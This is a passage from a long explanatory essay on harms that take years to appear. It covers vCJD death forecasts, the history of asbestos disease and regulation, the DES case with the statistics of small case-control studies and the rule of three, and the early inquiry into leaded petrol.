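| 31 years (6) | 0.0032% | 631,000 | 127 | 706 |

All three rows fit the 20 deaths perfectly. If the average incubation period is ten years, seven years is only slightly shorter than average, and the 20 deaths are already a sixth of the total. If the average is 31 years, the same deaths are rare early cases in a catastrophe. Lengthening the average from 25 to 31 years multiplies the total by more than forty. Even a skilled statistician could not choose between the rows in year seven, but could by years 11 to 13, when the three forecasts differ widely.

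### The published ranges

Simon Cousens and colleagues published the first forecast in *Nature* in January 1997, based on 14 cases. They tried incubation periods from 10 to 25 years. Arthur (1997) reported in the Independent article *Scientists predict CJD deaths for 30 years* that the death toll would probably be between 1,000 and 10,000. Cousens was more guarded at the press conference, which Leff covered for BioWorld Today, saying that the small number of cases helped to rule out the most catastrophic scenarios but that the data were compatible with anything from hundreds to thousands of new cases. His co-author Peter Smith thought a clear picture might take up to four years to emerge.

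At first, the likely number of deaths became less clear. Sir John Pattison, who chaired the government's Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, knew of 26 British cases when he wrote *The Emergence of Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy and Related Diseases*. Pattison (1998) thought it was too early to predict accurately because nobody could determine the average incubation period. In 1999 the prion researcher John Collinge gave the widest range. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite him as saying there might be no more than another 100 cases, or eventually up to a million.

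In January 2000, scientists at Oxford calculated that there would be at most 14,000 human cases if the rate of new cases did not rise for another year (Farmers Weekly, *CJD toll likely to be lower*, 2000). The rate did rise, and deaths went up from 15 in 1999 to 28 in 2000. Anderson's group also published a forecast in 2000, with a range of 63 to 136,000 deaths. By the end of December, 84 people had died, already more than the lower bound.

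Deaths began to fall after 2000, and the forecasts fell with them. *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic* (d'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith, 2001) found that the cases so far were compatible with anything from a few hundred to several million infections. It also found an upper limit on deaths, which my invented table leaves out.

If millions of people were infected, the average incubation period had to be much longer than a human life, so most of them would die of something else and the disease could kill at most several thousand.

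At about the same time, another team forecast about 205 cases in all, with a 95% chance of no more than 403. Innovations Report's *BSE's epidemic proportions* reports that Cousens was surprised at such certainty. The actual total was close to the forecast, although the team had assumed an incubation period of about 17 years and later estimates are nearer 12.

In *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (2003), Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues reported how quickly their upper limit for future deaths had fallen. It was about 50,000 with data to the end of 2000, 7,000 with another year of data, and 540 a year after that, when their best estimate was 40. They attributed the whole reduction to two years of falling deaths and to patients' ages remaining stable. *Epidemiological evidence of higher susceptibility to vCJD in the young* (2004) gives a forecast of 172 cases in total, six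 fewer than the present figure.

### Genetic type and the appendix surveys

These later forecasts covered only part of the population. Everyone has two copies of the prion protein gene, and at a position called codon 129 each copy codes for either the amino acid methionine (M) or valine (V). About 40% of people of European ancestry are MM, about half are MV and the rest are VV. All tested patients with a definite diagnosis were MM except one, an MV patient who died in 2016.

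People with the other types may be resistant, or they may take longer to fall ill. The second possibility worried epidemiologists because some people with the MV type have developed other prion diseases 40 or 50 years after exposure. These include kuru, once epidemic in Papua New Guinea, and CJD caught from contaminated medical treatments.

Surveys of human tissue added to the worry. Abnormal prion protein builds up in the appendix and tonsils of vCJD patients, so researchers could look for silent infections in organs removed for other reasons. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) describes a survey that found three positives among 11,246 appendices. Researchers who screened 85,000 tonsils found no positives with one method, but found one when they used a different method on a subset of 10,000. A larger appendix survey then put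 the rate at about 1 in 2,000, according to *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population*. In a country of 60 million, that rate would mean 30,000 people with the abnormal protein, or about 170 for every person who has died of vCJD.

Scientists disagree about whether the positives come from people incubating vCJD, people who will carry the agent for life without falling ill, or people whose abnormal protein has nothing to do with BSE. Roberts and colleagues point out that researchers also found the protein in appendices from before 1980, when nobody had recorded BSE, and in people born after 1996, when strict food controls were in force. The rate was much the same in every birth cohort, whereas vCJD mostly killed young people, with half of the first 121 victims dying at 28 or younger. The rate was also higher in VV people, none of whom has had suspected or confirmed vCJD, than in MM people.

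This is strong evidence against treating 1 in 2,000 as the proportion of people who will become ill. The positive results could still be related to BSE, because people may have been exposed to the agent before vets noticed the disease, and people with the VV genotype may carry the agent harmlessly.

### The second wave that has not come

People carrying the infection without symptoms could still infect others by giving blood. Three people developed vCJD after transfusions from donors who later fell ill with it. Garske and Ghani therefore modelled both slow-developing infections from food and spread through transfusion. Their central estimate in 2010 was 390 further cases, with a 95% range of 84 to 3,000, most of them from untraceable transfusions. They expected any second peak between 2020 and 2035, at around ten cases a year, but stressed that it might not happen. Britain has had no known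 case since 2016.

Roberts and colleagues used that long silence to revise the forecast. They tried many combinations of incubation period and susceptibility for people who are not MM, and gave each a weight equal to the probability that it would produce exactly one case, in 2016, and none in any other year:

weight = μ₂₀₁₆ × e^(−μ_past)

Here μ₂₀₁₆ is the number of cases that the combination predicts for 2016, and μ_past is the number it predicts for all years so far. The exponential term heavily penalises any combination that predicts many past cases. The best fit was an incubation period of 30 years and an attack rate 0.7% of that in MM people. Averaging over all combinations, they estimated a mean of 2.7 further cases and a 48% chance of none. A distribution with more very long incubation periods raised the mean to 6.6, and their deliberately pessimistic scenario gave 65.

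The low numbers may not be final. When the team fitted its model for MM people using only cases up to 2008, it predicted about three cases for 2009 to 2023, but there were twelve. Doctors may also be missing cases. The illness of the MV patient who died in 2016 looked more like ordinary CJD, and only an examination of brain tissue can settle the diagnosis. Two decades ago pathologists autopsied 70% to 80% of suspected CJD cases, but in recent years they have autopsied fewer than 10%.

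Surveillance of cattle continues too. *Classical BSE case confirmed in Dumfries and Galloway* (Case, 2026), in Farmers Weekly, reported that a cow on a Scottish farm had the disease, almost forty years after vets first identified it. This finding shows that a country may have to keep monitoring its cattle for decades, though one infected cow is not evidence of a new danger to people.

### Why so few people died

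The low toll could mean that people are hard to infect, that the controls worked or that the warnings were exaggerated. All three could be true, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The timing favours the first explanation. About 500,000 infected cows entered the British food chain between 1980 and 1989, according to Innovations Report, or roughly two thirds of the total that Ghani and colleagues estimate up to 1996. The offal ban of November 1989 could not protect people from what they had already eaten. Many of these animals were young and probably contained little of the agent. Even so, half a million infected cattle led to fewer than 200 deaths, so BSE must either rarely infect people or rarely make them ill. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, a review from 2017, likewise suggests a significant barrier between cattle and humans. The death count does not show whether people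 resisted infection or were infected without becoming ill. The appendix surveys could help answer this, but scientists disagree about what they found.

The offal ban probably saved lives as well, because it kept at least some of the most infectious tissue out of food while confirmed cattle cases rose from 7,137 in 1989 to 36,682 in 1992. Nobody can say how many lives it saved. In their 2003 model, Ghani and colleagues had to let the effectiveness of the controls vary from 0 to 100%. Human deaths peaked in 2000, about eleven years after the ban, but this can't independently confirm that exposure peaked in 1989, because the modellers estimated the incubation period partly by assuming that it did.

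The effect of the blood controls is uncertain for similar reasons. Since 1999 Britain has removed white cells from all donated blood, and no transmission is known from blood treated this way. Roberts and colleagues credit the measure with strong protection. Garske and Ghani had cited an estimate that it removes only about 40% of infectivity, a reduction that might make no difference if one unit contains thousands of infectious doses. There may also have been few infectious donors.

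The warning that BSE might kill people was correct. The figure of 136,000 deaths was the highest that the data could not yet exclude, not a prediction. Newspapers easily blurred this distinction. In January 2002 Farmers Weekly's *CJD from sheep could kill thousands* gave a figure of up to 150,000 deaths if BSE had entered the national sheep flock, although Neil Ferguson, who led the research, said that his team had not tried to estimate how likely that was. Central estimates are a fairer test of the forecasters. The 1,000 to 10,000 deaths that Arthur reported as probable was much too high, and the 2010 estimate of 390 looks too high so far. All the forecasts that came close were made after annual deaths had begun to fall.

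Ministers had to act before then. In 1998 the agricultural departments expected to spend £4.2 billion on the crisis between 1996 and 2001, mostly on compensation, including payments for cattle over thirty months old, which were banned from food. The ban reduced exposure: Ghani and colleagues estimated that only about one animal within a year of showing symptoms entered the British food supply in 2000, against 52 in France, which had far fewer cases of BSE. Infected beef rarely killed anyone, so the ban may have saved few lives, but nobody had the data to work that out in 1996.

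## Asbestos and the drug DES, two harms that took decades to appear

BSE forecasters had to guess how long the human disease took to develop, but doctors know the typical delay for asbestos. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears on average about 40 years after a person first breathes in the fibres. The harm from DES, a synthetic hormone, was hard to see because doctors gave the drug to pregnant women and the cancer appeared in their daughters. Latency explains some of the delay in recognising both harms, but much less than one might expect.

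### The factory inspectors and the early inquiries

Mining of white asbestos began at Thetford in Canada in 1879. Within twenty years, manufacturers had developed over 100 products from it and reports of serious disease had started to appear, according to Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos* in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection.

Lucy Deane's 1898 report described the jagged dust and listed asbestos work among four dusty trades whose danger was easy to demonstrate. She knew of cases in which doctors had blamed the work for lung damage. Women inspectors made similar observations in annual reports in 1909 and 1910. Although these reports circulated widely among politicians and officials, nobody refuted the observations or acted on them.

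Deane also foresaw why such reports would fail to convince people. She wrote that every unhealthy industry has some old workers who seem to thrive on it, because they are the survivors. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers told him about the pensioners who still came to the annual party. Deane thought that only comparative statistics of deaths or illness would settle the matter, and that an inspector had practically no chance of compiling those for a single factory. Suppose that 100 people start work, 40 fall ill and 30 of the sick ones leave. A visitor will find 10 sick people among the 70 who remain, or 14%, although 40% of those who started fell ill.

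In 1899 Dr Montague Murray of Charing Cross Hospital in London saw a 33-year-old man with lung disease who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The patient said that he was one of ten people working in the carding room when he started, and that the other nine had all died at about thirty. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, but his only evidence for the deaths was the man's account. He added that the disease was now less likely to occur because factories were said to take considerable trouble over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list. Nobody checked the nine deaths or examined the surviving workers at the factory, although either would have taken little work. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, but his report had little effect either.

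Experiments with rats in 1911 made the British Factory Department suspicious enough of asbestos dust to press for exhaust ventilation in the dustiest processes. Its later inquiries, the last in 1917, found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The insurers had no better science than the inspectors, but suspicion was enough for them to act because they stood to lose money if it was right.

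### Merewether and Price, 1930

The British government finally ordered a proper study of asbestos disease after doctors in two factory towns published their cases. Nellie Kershaw, who worked at the Turner Brothers asbestos factory in Rochdale, died in 1924. Her doctor attributed her death to asbestos poisoning and said he saw ten to twelve such cases a year.

In 1930, E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, reported on their examination of 363 asbestos workers. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Nobody employed for less than four years had it, but 66% of those employed for twenty years or more did. The true rates were probably higher, because they examined only people still at work.

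Their results show that a survey of new recruits in the same factories would have found no disease. American investigators made a similar mistake during the Second World War, when they examined workers in four naval shipyards, found three cases of asbestosis among the pipe coverers, and concluded that the job was safe below a certain dust level. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* points out that the great majority of the workers had less than five years' exposure, so the survey was unlikely to detect a disease with a longer latency.

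Britain responded in 1931 with dust regulations, medical surveillance and a compensation scheme, the world's first for asbestos. Enforcement was weak, with only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and did not cover people who used the products. Researchers also concentrated on factories, which the epidemiologist Julian Peto later called a "stupid mistake". In the 1960s the American doctor Irving Selikoff studied insulation workers, using trade union records because an employer had refused him access to company records. He examined 392 workers with at least twenty years' exposure and found asbestosis in 339 of them, or 86%.

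### Lung cancer in 1955, mesothelioma in 1960

Doctors in Britain, Germany and the United States began reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s. German officials were the first to accept the connection. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, Nordmann and Sorge estimated that about 12% of people with asbestosis might develop lung cancer, and produced lung tumours in mice that inhaled white asbestos. In 1943 the German government made lung cancer compensable in workers who also had asbestosis.

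In Rochdale, Turner Brothers investigated three times and found no sign of the problem, but the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the company asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to investigate. He followed 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years where they were liable to breathe in asbestos, and compared their deaths with those expected among men in general. Thirty-nine of the men died, against 15.4 expected, and 11 of them died from lung cancer, against 0.8 expected. With 0.8 expected, chance alone would produce 11 or more lung cancer deaths in about one study in a billion.

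Smoking could not explain the result either. It multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about ten, so even if all 113 men had smoked and only half of all British men had, smoking would have raised their death rate from lung cancer to less than twice the national average. Doll found a rate nearly fourteen times the average. Turner's directors tried to suppress the findings, but Doll published them in *Mortality from Lung Cancer in Asbestos Workers* (1955). The British government took another thirty years to accept lung cancer caused by asbestos as grounds for compensation, and then only for people who also had asbestosis.

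In 1956 C. A. Sleggs, a doctor in Kimberley, South Africa, was treating patients with grossly thickened lung linings. Biopsies of two of them showed features of mesothelioma, then thought to be a very rare tumour, and he grew uneasy as more cases arrived. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described 33 patients seen in four years. Apart from these, pathologists in Johannesburg had diagnosed no such tumours in 10,000 lungs examined over five years.

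Asbestos was not an obvious cause at first, because the patients included housewives, farmers, cattle herders, an insurance agent and an accountant, none of whom worked in an asbestos mine. Wagner and his colleagues traced where each patient had lived and worked since childhood, and found a probable exposure for all but one. The accountant had left the mining district at the age of seven, and his only later contact with asbestos was auditing a mine's books. A farmer had hauled asbestos by donkey wagon as a boy and had often slept on the sacks. A doctor who asked only about a patient's present job would have missed nearly all of these exposures.

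Evidence from Britain soon followed. Newhouse and Thompson (1965) studied 76 patients with mesothelioma from the records of the London Hospital. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with somebody who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. The researchers examined lung tissue or sputum from 47 of the patients and found asbestosis or asbestos bodies, which are coated fibres, in 30. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. They also knew that a few months' exposure could be enough, whereas asbestosis and most lung cancers seemed to need ten years or more.

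### From 1964 to the ban

Evidence in 1964 that a few months' exposure to asbestos could kill gave governments strong grounds for severe restrictions. Britain's next regulations, in 1969, set a limit for dust in factories without taking cancer into account. Peto later calculated that one in ten workers exposed at the permitted level would develop asbestosis. Asbestos imports into the countries of the European Union did not peak until the mid-1970s.

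Some doctors and manufacturers still considered asbestos indispensable. It insulated boilers, lined brakes and protected buildings from fire, and in 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. The argument was serious in principle, since a ban that led to more fires would also have killed people. Gee and Greenberg reply that the journal offered little evidence that asbestos had no substitute. Many American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and substitutes for most other uses existed by the 1970s. Asbestos remained cheap because its price did not include the cost of the illness it caused, which fell on workers, their families and the health service.

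Another argument for waiting, dating from Murray's evidence of 1906, was that conditions had improved and doctors were seeing cases caused by earlier, worse conditions. This was often partly true. Dust levels in factories did fall, but because the disease takes decades to appear, nobody could yet tell whether people who had just started work would fall ill. By the time enough years had passed to find out, conditions had changed again and the same claim could be made about the next generation. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". In 1964 researchers told a New York conference that the particular dangers of the work in the regulated part of the Rochdale factory might have been "completely eliminated", although too few workers had spent their whole careers under the better conditions for anyone to know.

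A 1982 Yorkshire Television documentary did more than the scientific papers to persuade ministers to act. It was about Alice Jefferson, who had worked in an asbestos factory for a few months and had mesothelioma at 47. Doll criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional. After the broadcast, the government tightened the exposure limits and introduced licensing. It banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 (Kazan-Allen, *Asbestos Finally Banned in the United Kingdom*). *The Asbestos (Prohibitions) (Amendment) Regulations 1999* banned the import, supply and new use of white asbestos from 24 November 1999. Some products, such as aircraft parts and vehicle brake linings, were exempt, in some cases temporarily, and material already in buildings could stay there.

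A Dutch study commissioned by the campaign group Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 people expected to become victims in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace had an interest in a high number, but even on these figures 18,600 people would still have become victims, mostly because they had been exposed before 1965.

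### Why deaths kept rising after use fell

*Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), from the Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace safety regulator, dates the heavy industrial use of asbestos to between 1950 and 1980. Deaths from mesothelioma rose much later, reaching about 2,500 a year in the 2010s, ten times the number in the early 1970s, before falling to 2,146 in 2024. More than 70% of those who die of the disease are now over 75.

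The back-calculation equation from the BSE forecasts, which relates each year's cases to past exposure, explains this pattern. The regulator gives a latency of "typically at least 30 years". If the latency were always 40 years, the curve of deaths would have the same shape as the curve of exposure, 40 years later. Exposure that peaked in 1970 would cause the most deaths in 2010, and a ban in 1999 would prevent no deaths before 2039. Real latencies vary, so the curve of deaths is wider and flatter, but it still rises for decades after exposure has begun to fall.

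Because asbestos diseases take decades to appear, it is dangerous to judge a policy by current deaths. In the early 1970s a minister could have looked at roughly 250 deaths a year from mesothelioma and thought the problem small. Most of the people who would die of it in the 2010s had already breathed in the fibres or soon would. A medical student at the Middlesex Hospital in London was exposed in that period, when damaged pipe insulation shed blue asbestos into the tunnels between buildings. He worked there for four years between 1966 and 1973, after most experts had accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. He became a surgeon and died of the disease at 47.

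### How growth multiplies the damage

Latency does the most harm when use of a product is growing quickly. Suppose that yearly exposure doubles every *d* years and that the harm appears *L* years after exposure. If *E*₀ is the exposure in year 0, exposure in year *t* is

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Doctors who recognise the harm in year *T* are looking at people exposed in year *T* − *L*. Dividing the exposure in year *T* by the exposure in year *T* − *L* gives

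*E*(*T*) / *E*(*T* − *L*) = 2^(*L*/*d*).

If exposure keeps growing during the years a harm takes to appear, current exposure is larger than the exposure that caused the visible cases. With a latency of 20 years and exposure doubling every 10, exposure has doubled twice and is now 4 times as large. If it doubles every five years, it is 16 times as large.

The same assumptions show how much of the harm is still to come. If growth has continued for a long time, total exposure up to any date also doubles every *d* years. The share of that exposure old enough to have caused visible harm is therefore 1 divided by the factor, and the rest is too recent to have done so.

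| Latency (*L*) | Doubling time (*d*) | Current exposure compared with the exposure behind the visible cases | Share of all exposure so far that is too recent to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20 years | 2 times | 50% |
| 20 years | 10 years | 4 times | 75% |
| 20 years | 5 years | 16 times | 94% |
| 40 years | 10 years | 16 times | 94% |
| 40 years | 5 years | 256 times | 99.6% |

The calculation assumes that growth is steady, that every case has the same latency, that each unit of exposure does the same amount of harm, and that people recognise the harm as soon as it appears. Real cases depart from all four assumptions. Markets fill up, so few products double eight times in 40 years. Latencies vary, and the earliest patients tend to be those with unusually short latencies, so an alert doctor can notice the harm sooner than the average latency suggests. Better ventilation may also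 make each tonne of a material less harmful than before. These three departures usually make the true factor smaller than the calculated one.

Slow recognition makes this factor larger. If officials take another ten years to accept the evidence and exposure keeps doubling every ten years, the factor in the 20-year case rises from 4 to 8. Asbestos use in Britain did not grow steadily enough for anyone to calculate a single factor for it. But the calculation shows why a few early cases of a slow disease should worry people more when sales are rising than when they are flat.

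### The three delays for asbestos

Asbestosis and mesothelioma need separate dates, because people recognised the first disease long before anyone could have known much about the second.

- **From first use to first warning:** nineteen years for lung disease, from the start of mining in 1879 to Deane's report in 1898. For mesothelioma the delay was about eighty years, to the South African paper of 1960, although doctors had noticed a few cases in asbestos workers in the 1940s and 1950s. Much of this second delay was unavoidable, since the tumour takes about 40 years to appear and doctors disputed whether it existed as a separate disease.
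- **From warning to expert assessment:** eight years to the inquiry of 1906, which heard about asbestos and passed over it, and thirty-two to Merewether and Price in 1930. Nothing about the disease required the longer wait. Their method was to examine workers and ask how long they had been employed, and an inspector with a doctor's help could have done that in 1900. For mesothelioma, expert agreement took about four years.
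- **From assessment to effective control:** sixty-nine years from the 1930 study to the ban of 1999, with weak regulations for most of that time. Counting from 1964, when most experts accepted the cause of mesothelioma, it took twenty-one years to ban blue and brown asbestos and thirty-five to ban white. People knew of a serious harm throughout, and strict dust control for the sake of asbestosis would also have reduced the cancers that nobody had yet foreseen.

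### DES: a drug that did not work

The European Environment Agency also has a case history of DES (diethylstilbestrol), a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. From the 1940s, doctors gave it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. A trial published in 1953 showed that it did not work, but doctors kept prescribing it.

The trial showed only that the drug was useless for this purpose, and gave no reason to suspect harm. That should still have been enough to end its use, under the rule that acting on a warning is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/*H*. Giving up a drug that has no benefit sacrifices almost nothing, so *C*, the loss from acting, is close to zero and even a very small chance of serious harm justifies stopping. Nobody needed to know what DES did to a developing baby, only that a hormone might affect it and that the mother gained nothing from the risk.

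But a trial result does not change practice by itself. Most pregnancies succeed with or without treatment, so a doctor who prescribed DES would usually see a healthy baby and could conclude that the drug had helped. Deane's factory visitors made a similar mistake when they met the healthy old workers. Neither the doctors nor the visitors could see what would have happened without the drug or the asbestos, and they needed a comparison group to find out.

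### Why a few patients were enough

In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken the drug while pregnant. They used a case-control study, in which researchers compare the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Such a study can be very small when the disease is rare and the exposure is a strong cause.

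For example, take eight patients and 32 healthy women, and suppose that seven of the 40 mothers took a certain drug. If the drug has nothing to do with the disease, those seven mothers are a random selection from the 40. There are 18,643,560 ways to choose seven people from 40, and in only eight of them do all seven belong to the group of eight patients' mothers (each way leaves out one of the eight). The probability that chance alone would put them all there is therefore

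8 / 18,643,560 ≈ 0.00000043,

or about 4 in 10 million.

Researchers often match each patient with controls born at about the same time and place, and they should then compare her only with those controls. If each patient has four controls, and one of the five mothers in each of seven such groups took the drug, the chance that it was the patient's mother every time is (1/5)⁷, or 1 in 78,125. This result is less extreme but still very hard to explain by luck. Even a team that had asked about 100 different exposures would expect a coincidence this large in fewer than one in 700 such studies.

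A tiny probability of getting a result by chance rules out chance, but not other explanations. Mothers of sick daughters may try harder than other mothers to remember what they took, so researchers prefer medical records made at the time. Doctors also gave DES to women whose pregnancies were already at risk, so a sceptic could reasonably ask whether the troubled pregnancy, rather than the drug, caused the cancer. Researchers can test this by comparing women with similar pregnancies who did and did not take DES. Studying more patients would not help with either problem if the researchers chose and questioned them in the same way.

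A common disease is much harder to connect with its cause than a rare one. Suppose that 10% of people develop some illness anyway and that a drug raises the figure to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 3,800 people who took the drug and as many who did not. No doctor would notice anything odd, because most of the users who fell ill would have done so without the drug. Yet among a million users, the drug would cause 20,000 extra illnesses. A drug that gave one user in 1,000 an otherwise unknown cancer would cause only 1,000 cases among the same number of users, but would probably attract attention much sooner.

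Asbestos caused both a rare disease and one that became common. Mesothelioma was so unusual that a run of cases at one hospital alarmed a local doctor, and 33 patients were enough to point to the cause. German officials accepted the link between asbestos and lung cancer while lung cancer was still fairly uncommon, but after the war smoking caused so many cases that the effect of asbestos became harder to distinguish. Later studies found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about five and smoking alone by about ten, while exposure to both multiplied it by more than 50. But a smoker with lung cancer looked like an ordinary victim of cigarettes even when asbestos had greatly increased his risk. The harms that people recognise early are therefore a biased sample that overrepresents unusual diseases.

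### What a clean trial can rule out

Before a product goes on sale, its makers may test it on a few hundred people and see no serious harm. The "rule of three" shows how little this proves. If each person has a probability *p* of being harmed, the chance that *n* people all escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

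(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p* the logarithm is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A trial of 300 people with no harmful events is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 100. At that rate, the exact probability that none of the 300 people would be harmed is 4.9%. If a million people then used the product, as many as 10,000 could be harmed, which would still be consistent with the trial's result. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people, and ruling out one above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. These numbers apply to harms that hardly ever occur without the product. For a common illness, a trial would have to be larger, because some participants would fall ill anyway.

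In this rule, *n* also includes only people whom the investigators followed long enough for the disease to appear. If a disease takes twenty years to appear and only 50 of a shipyard's 1,000 workers have twenty years' exposure, *n* is 50. If a survey of the shipyard finds no cases, the rate among long-serving workers could still be as high as 6%. The 950 newer workers make the survey look thorough but provide no information about that rate.

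The 1953 trial of DES measured whether mothers kept their pregnancies, which could be known within months. The daughters who might later develop cancer were infants when the results came out. Even a trial with ten times as many mothers would have missed the cancer unless the investigators had followed the children into adulthood. No daughters had been observed for long enough, so *n* was zero for this harm and 3/*n* set no upper limit on the risk.

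### The three delays for DES

- **From first use to first warning:** up to about thirty years, from the 1940s to the study of 1971. Nobody could have seen the cancer during the earlier part of this period, because the exposed daughters had to grow up first. Doctors could have seen from 1953 that the drug did not prevent miscarriage, and the eighteen years of prescribing that followed exposed mothers and babies to a risk with no benefit in return.
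- **From warning to expert assessment:** almost nothing, since the 1971 study was the work of specialists and was strong enough to serve as both.
- **From assessment to effective control:** less than a year in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration advised doctors against giving DES to pregnant women later in 1971. By then the daughters of everyone who had taken it since the 1940s had already been exposed.

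## Leaded petrol and the expert inquiry of 1925 and 1926

The American government asked experts about leaded petrol little more than two years after it went on sale. Seven specialists studied the question and found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that slow damage might appear later. That damage did appear in children, but American refiners did not start removing the lead until the 1970s.

### Lead in petrol and the deaths of 1924

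In the early 1920s General Motors wanted engines that compressed their fuel more, which would get more power from each gallon. Ordinary petrol ignited too early in such engines and made them "knock". In December 1921 the company's researchers in Dayton, Ohio, under Charles Kettering and Thomas Midgley, found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon stopped the knocking, at a cost of about a penny a gallon, according to Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005). The mixture went on sale on 1 February 1923 as "ethyl" gasoline, with no mention of lead in the name.

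The first documented warning came in October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang near the ground on busy streets and seriously threaten public health. The head of the service, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, asked General Motors about the danger. Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Needleman and Gee quote this exchange in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 collection.

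General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust fumes. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive. The contract with the bureau allowed Ethyl to comment on draft reports and required its approval of them. On 31 October 1924 the bureau announced that dangerous amounts of lead were unlikely to build up in the streets. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let dust accumulate.

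The announcement came at the end of a week in which five workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died after hallucinations and violent fits. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, later estimated that 11 to 15 men had died across all the plants and another 50 to 100 had been poisoned. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the manufacturers suspended sales everywhere.

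These men had handled the concentrated additive, which can kill within days. Drivers and pedestrians would be exposed to the lead after an engine had burned it, as a fine dust and in much smaller doses. The companies were right that the deaths were weak evidence about the danger from this dust.

### The conference of May 1925

Cumming invited both sides to a conference in Washington on 20 May. The US Public Health Service published the official transcript as *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). The companies had a serious case. Better engines would save petrol when geologists expected American oil to run short. Motorists had already bought about 300 million gallons of the new fuel, and nobody had documented a poisoning from ordinary use. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health officer and president of the American Public Health Association, saw nothing in large cities' statistics to justify banning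 it. Some of the alternatives were dangerous too. Frank Howard of Standard Oil pointed out that benzol, which made up about half of a popular fuel in Baltimore, could cause severe anaemia.

The companies also claimed that nothing else would prevent knocking, but they had weaker evidence for this. Midgley said in April 1925 that science knew of no other suitable material, although he had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking. Kovarik cites a government report of May 1925 that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends. People could honestly disagree about the cost of alcohol. Midgley had said in 1921 that alcohol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, whereas the Ford Motor Company wrote in 1925 that producers were making alcohol for 10 to 20 cents.

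Several doctors wanted proof of safety before leaded petrol was used. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that putting lead in all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of it over the country every year. M. de M. Touart, whose New York hospital had treated poisoned workers, wanted the fuel withheld until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous.

Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist speaking for the industry, put the burden of proof on the product's critics. He promised that sales would stop at once if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said that such a useful product should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions". He also admitted that his own examinations of exposed men were inconclusive and that someone should extend them.

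Both sides wanted facts, but they disagreed about whether people should keep burning leaded petrol while researchers collected them. Kehoe's rule let the companies sell the fuel without a study, so they had little reason to pay for one that might find harm. Touart's rule would have required a convincing study before they could sell any.

### A study of 252 men

The conference led to a committee of seven. One member, David Edsall of Harvard, had told the conference that the hazard was clear and that only long and careful study of many people could show its size. He signed the committee's report, which the government printed as *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926).

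The Surgeon General's committee (1926) had about seven months for its inquiry. Some users in Ohio still had stocks of the additive, so government doctors went to Dayton and Cincinnati in autumn 1925 and examined 252 men. They measured the lead in the men's faeces and counted stippled red blood cells, a sign that the body has absorbed lead.

| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash in faeces |
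|---|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and fuel workers, unleaded petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and fuel workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 | 83% |

This was careful work for its day. Only the doctor who took the job histories knew which men had used leaded petrol. The factory workers served as a check that the methods could detect lead poisoning. Several of them had clear symptoms, but none of the drivers or garage workers did. Drivers who used leaded petrol had absorbed no more lead than other drivers, but garage workers who handled it had absorbed slightly more than other garage workers.

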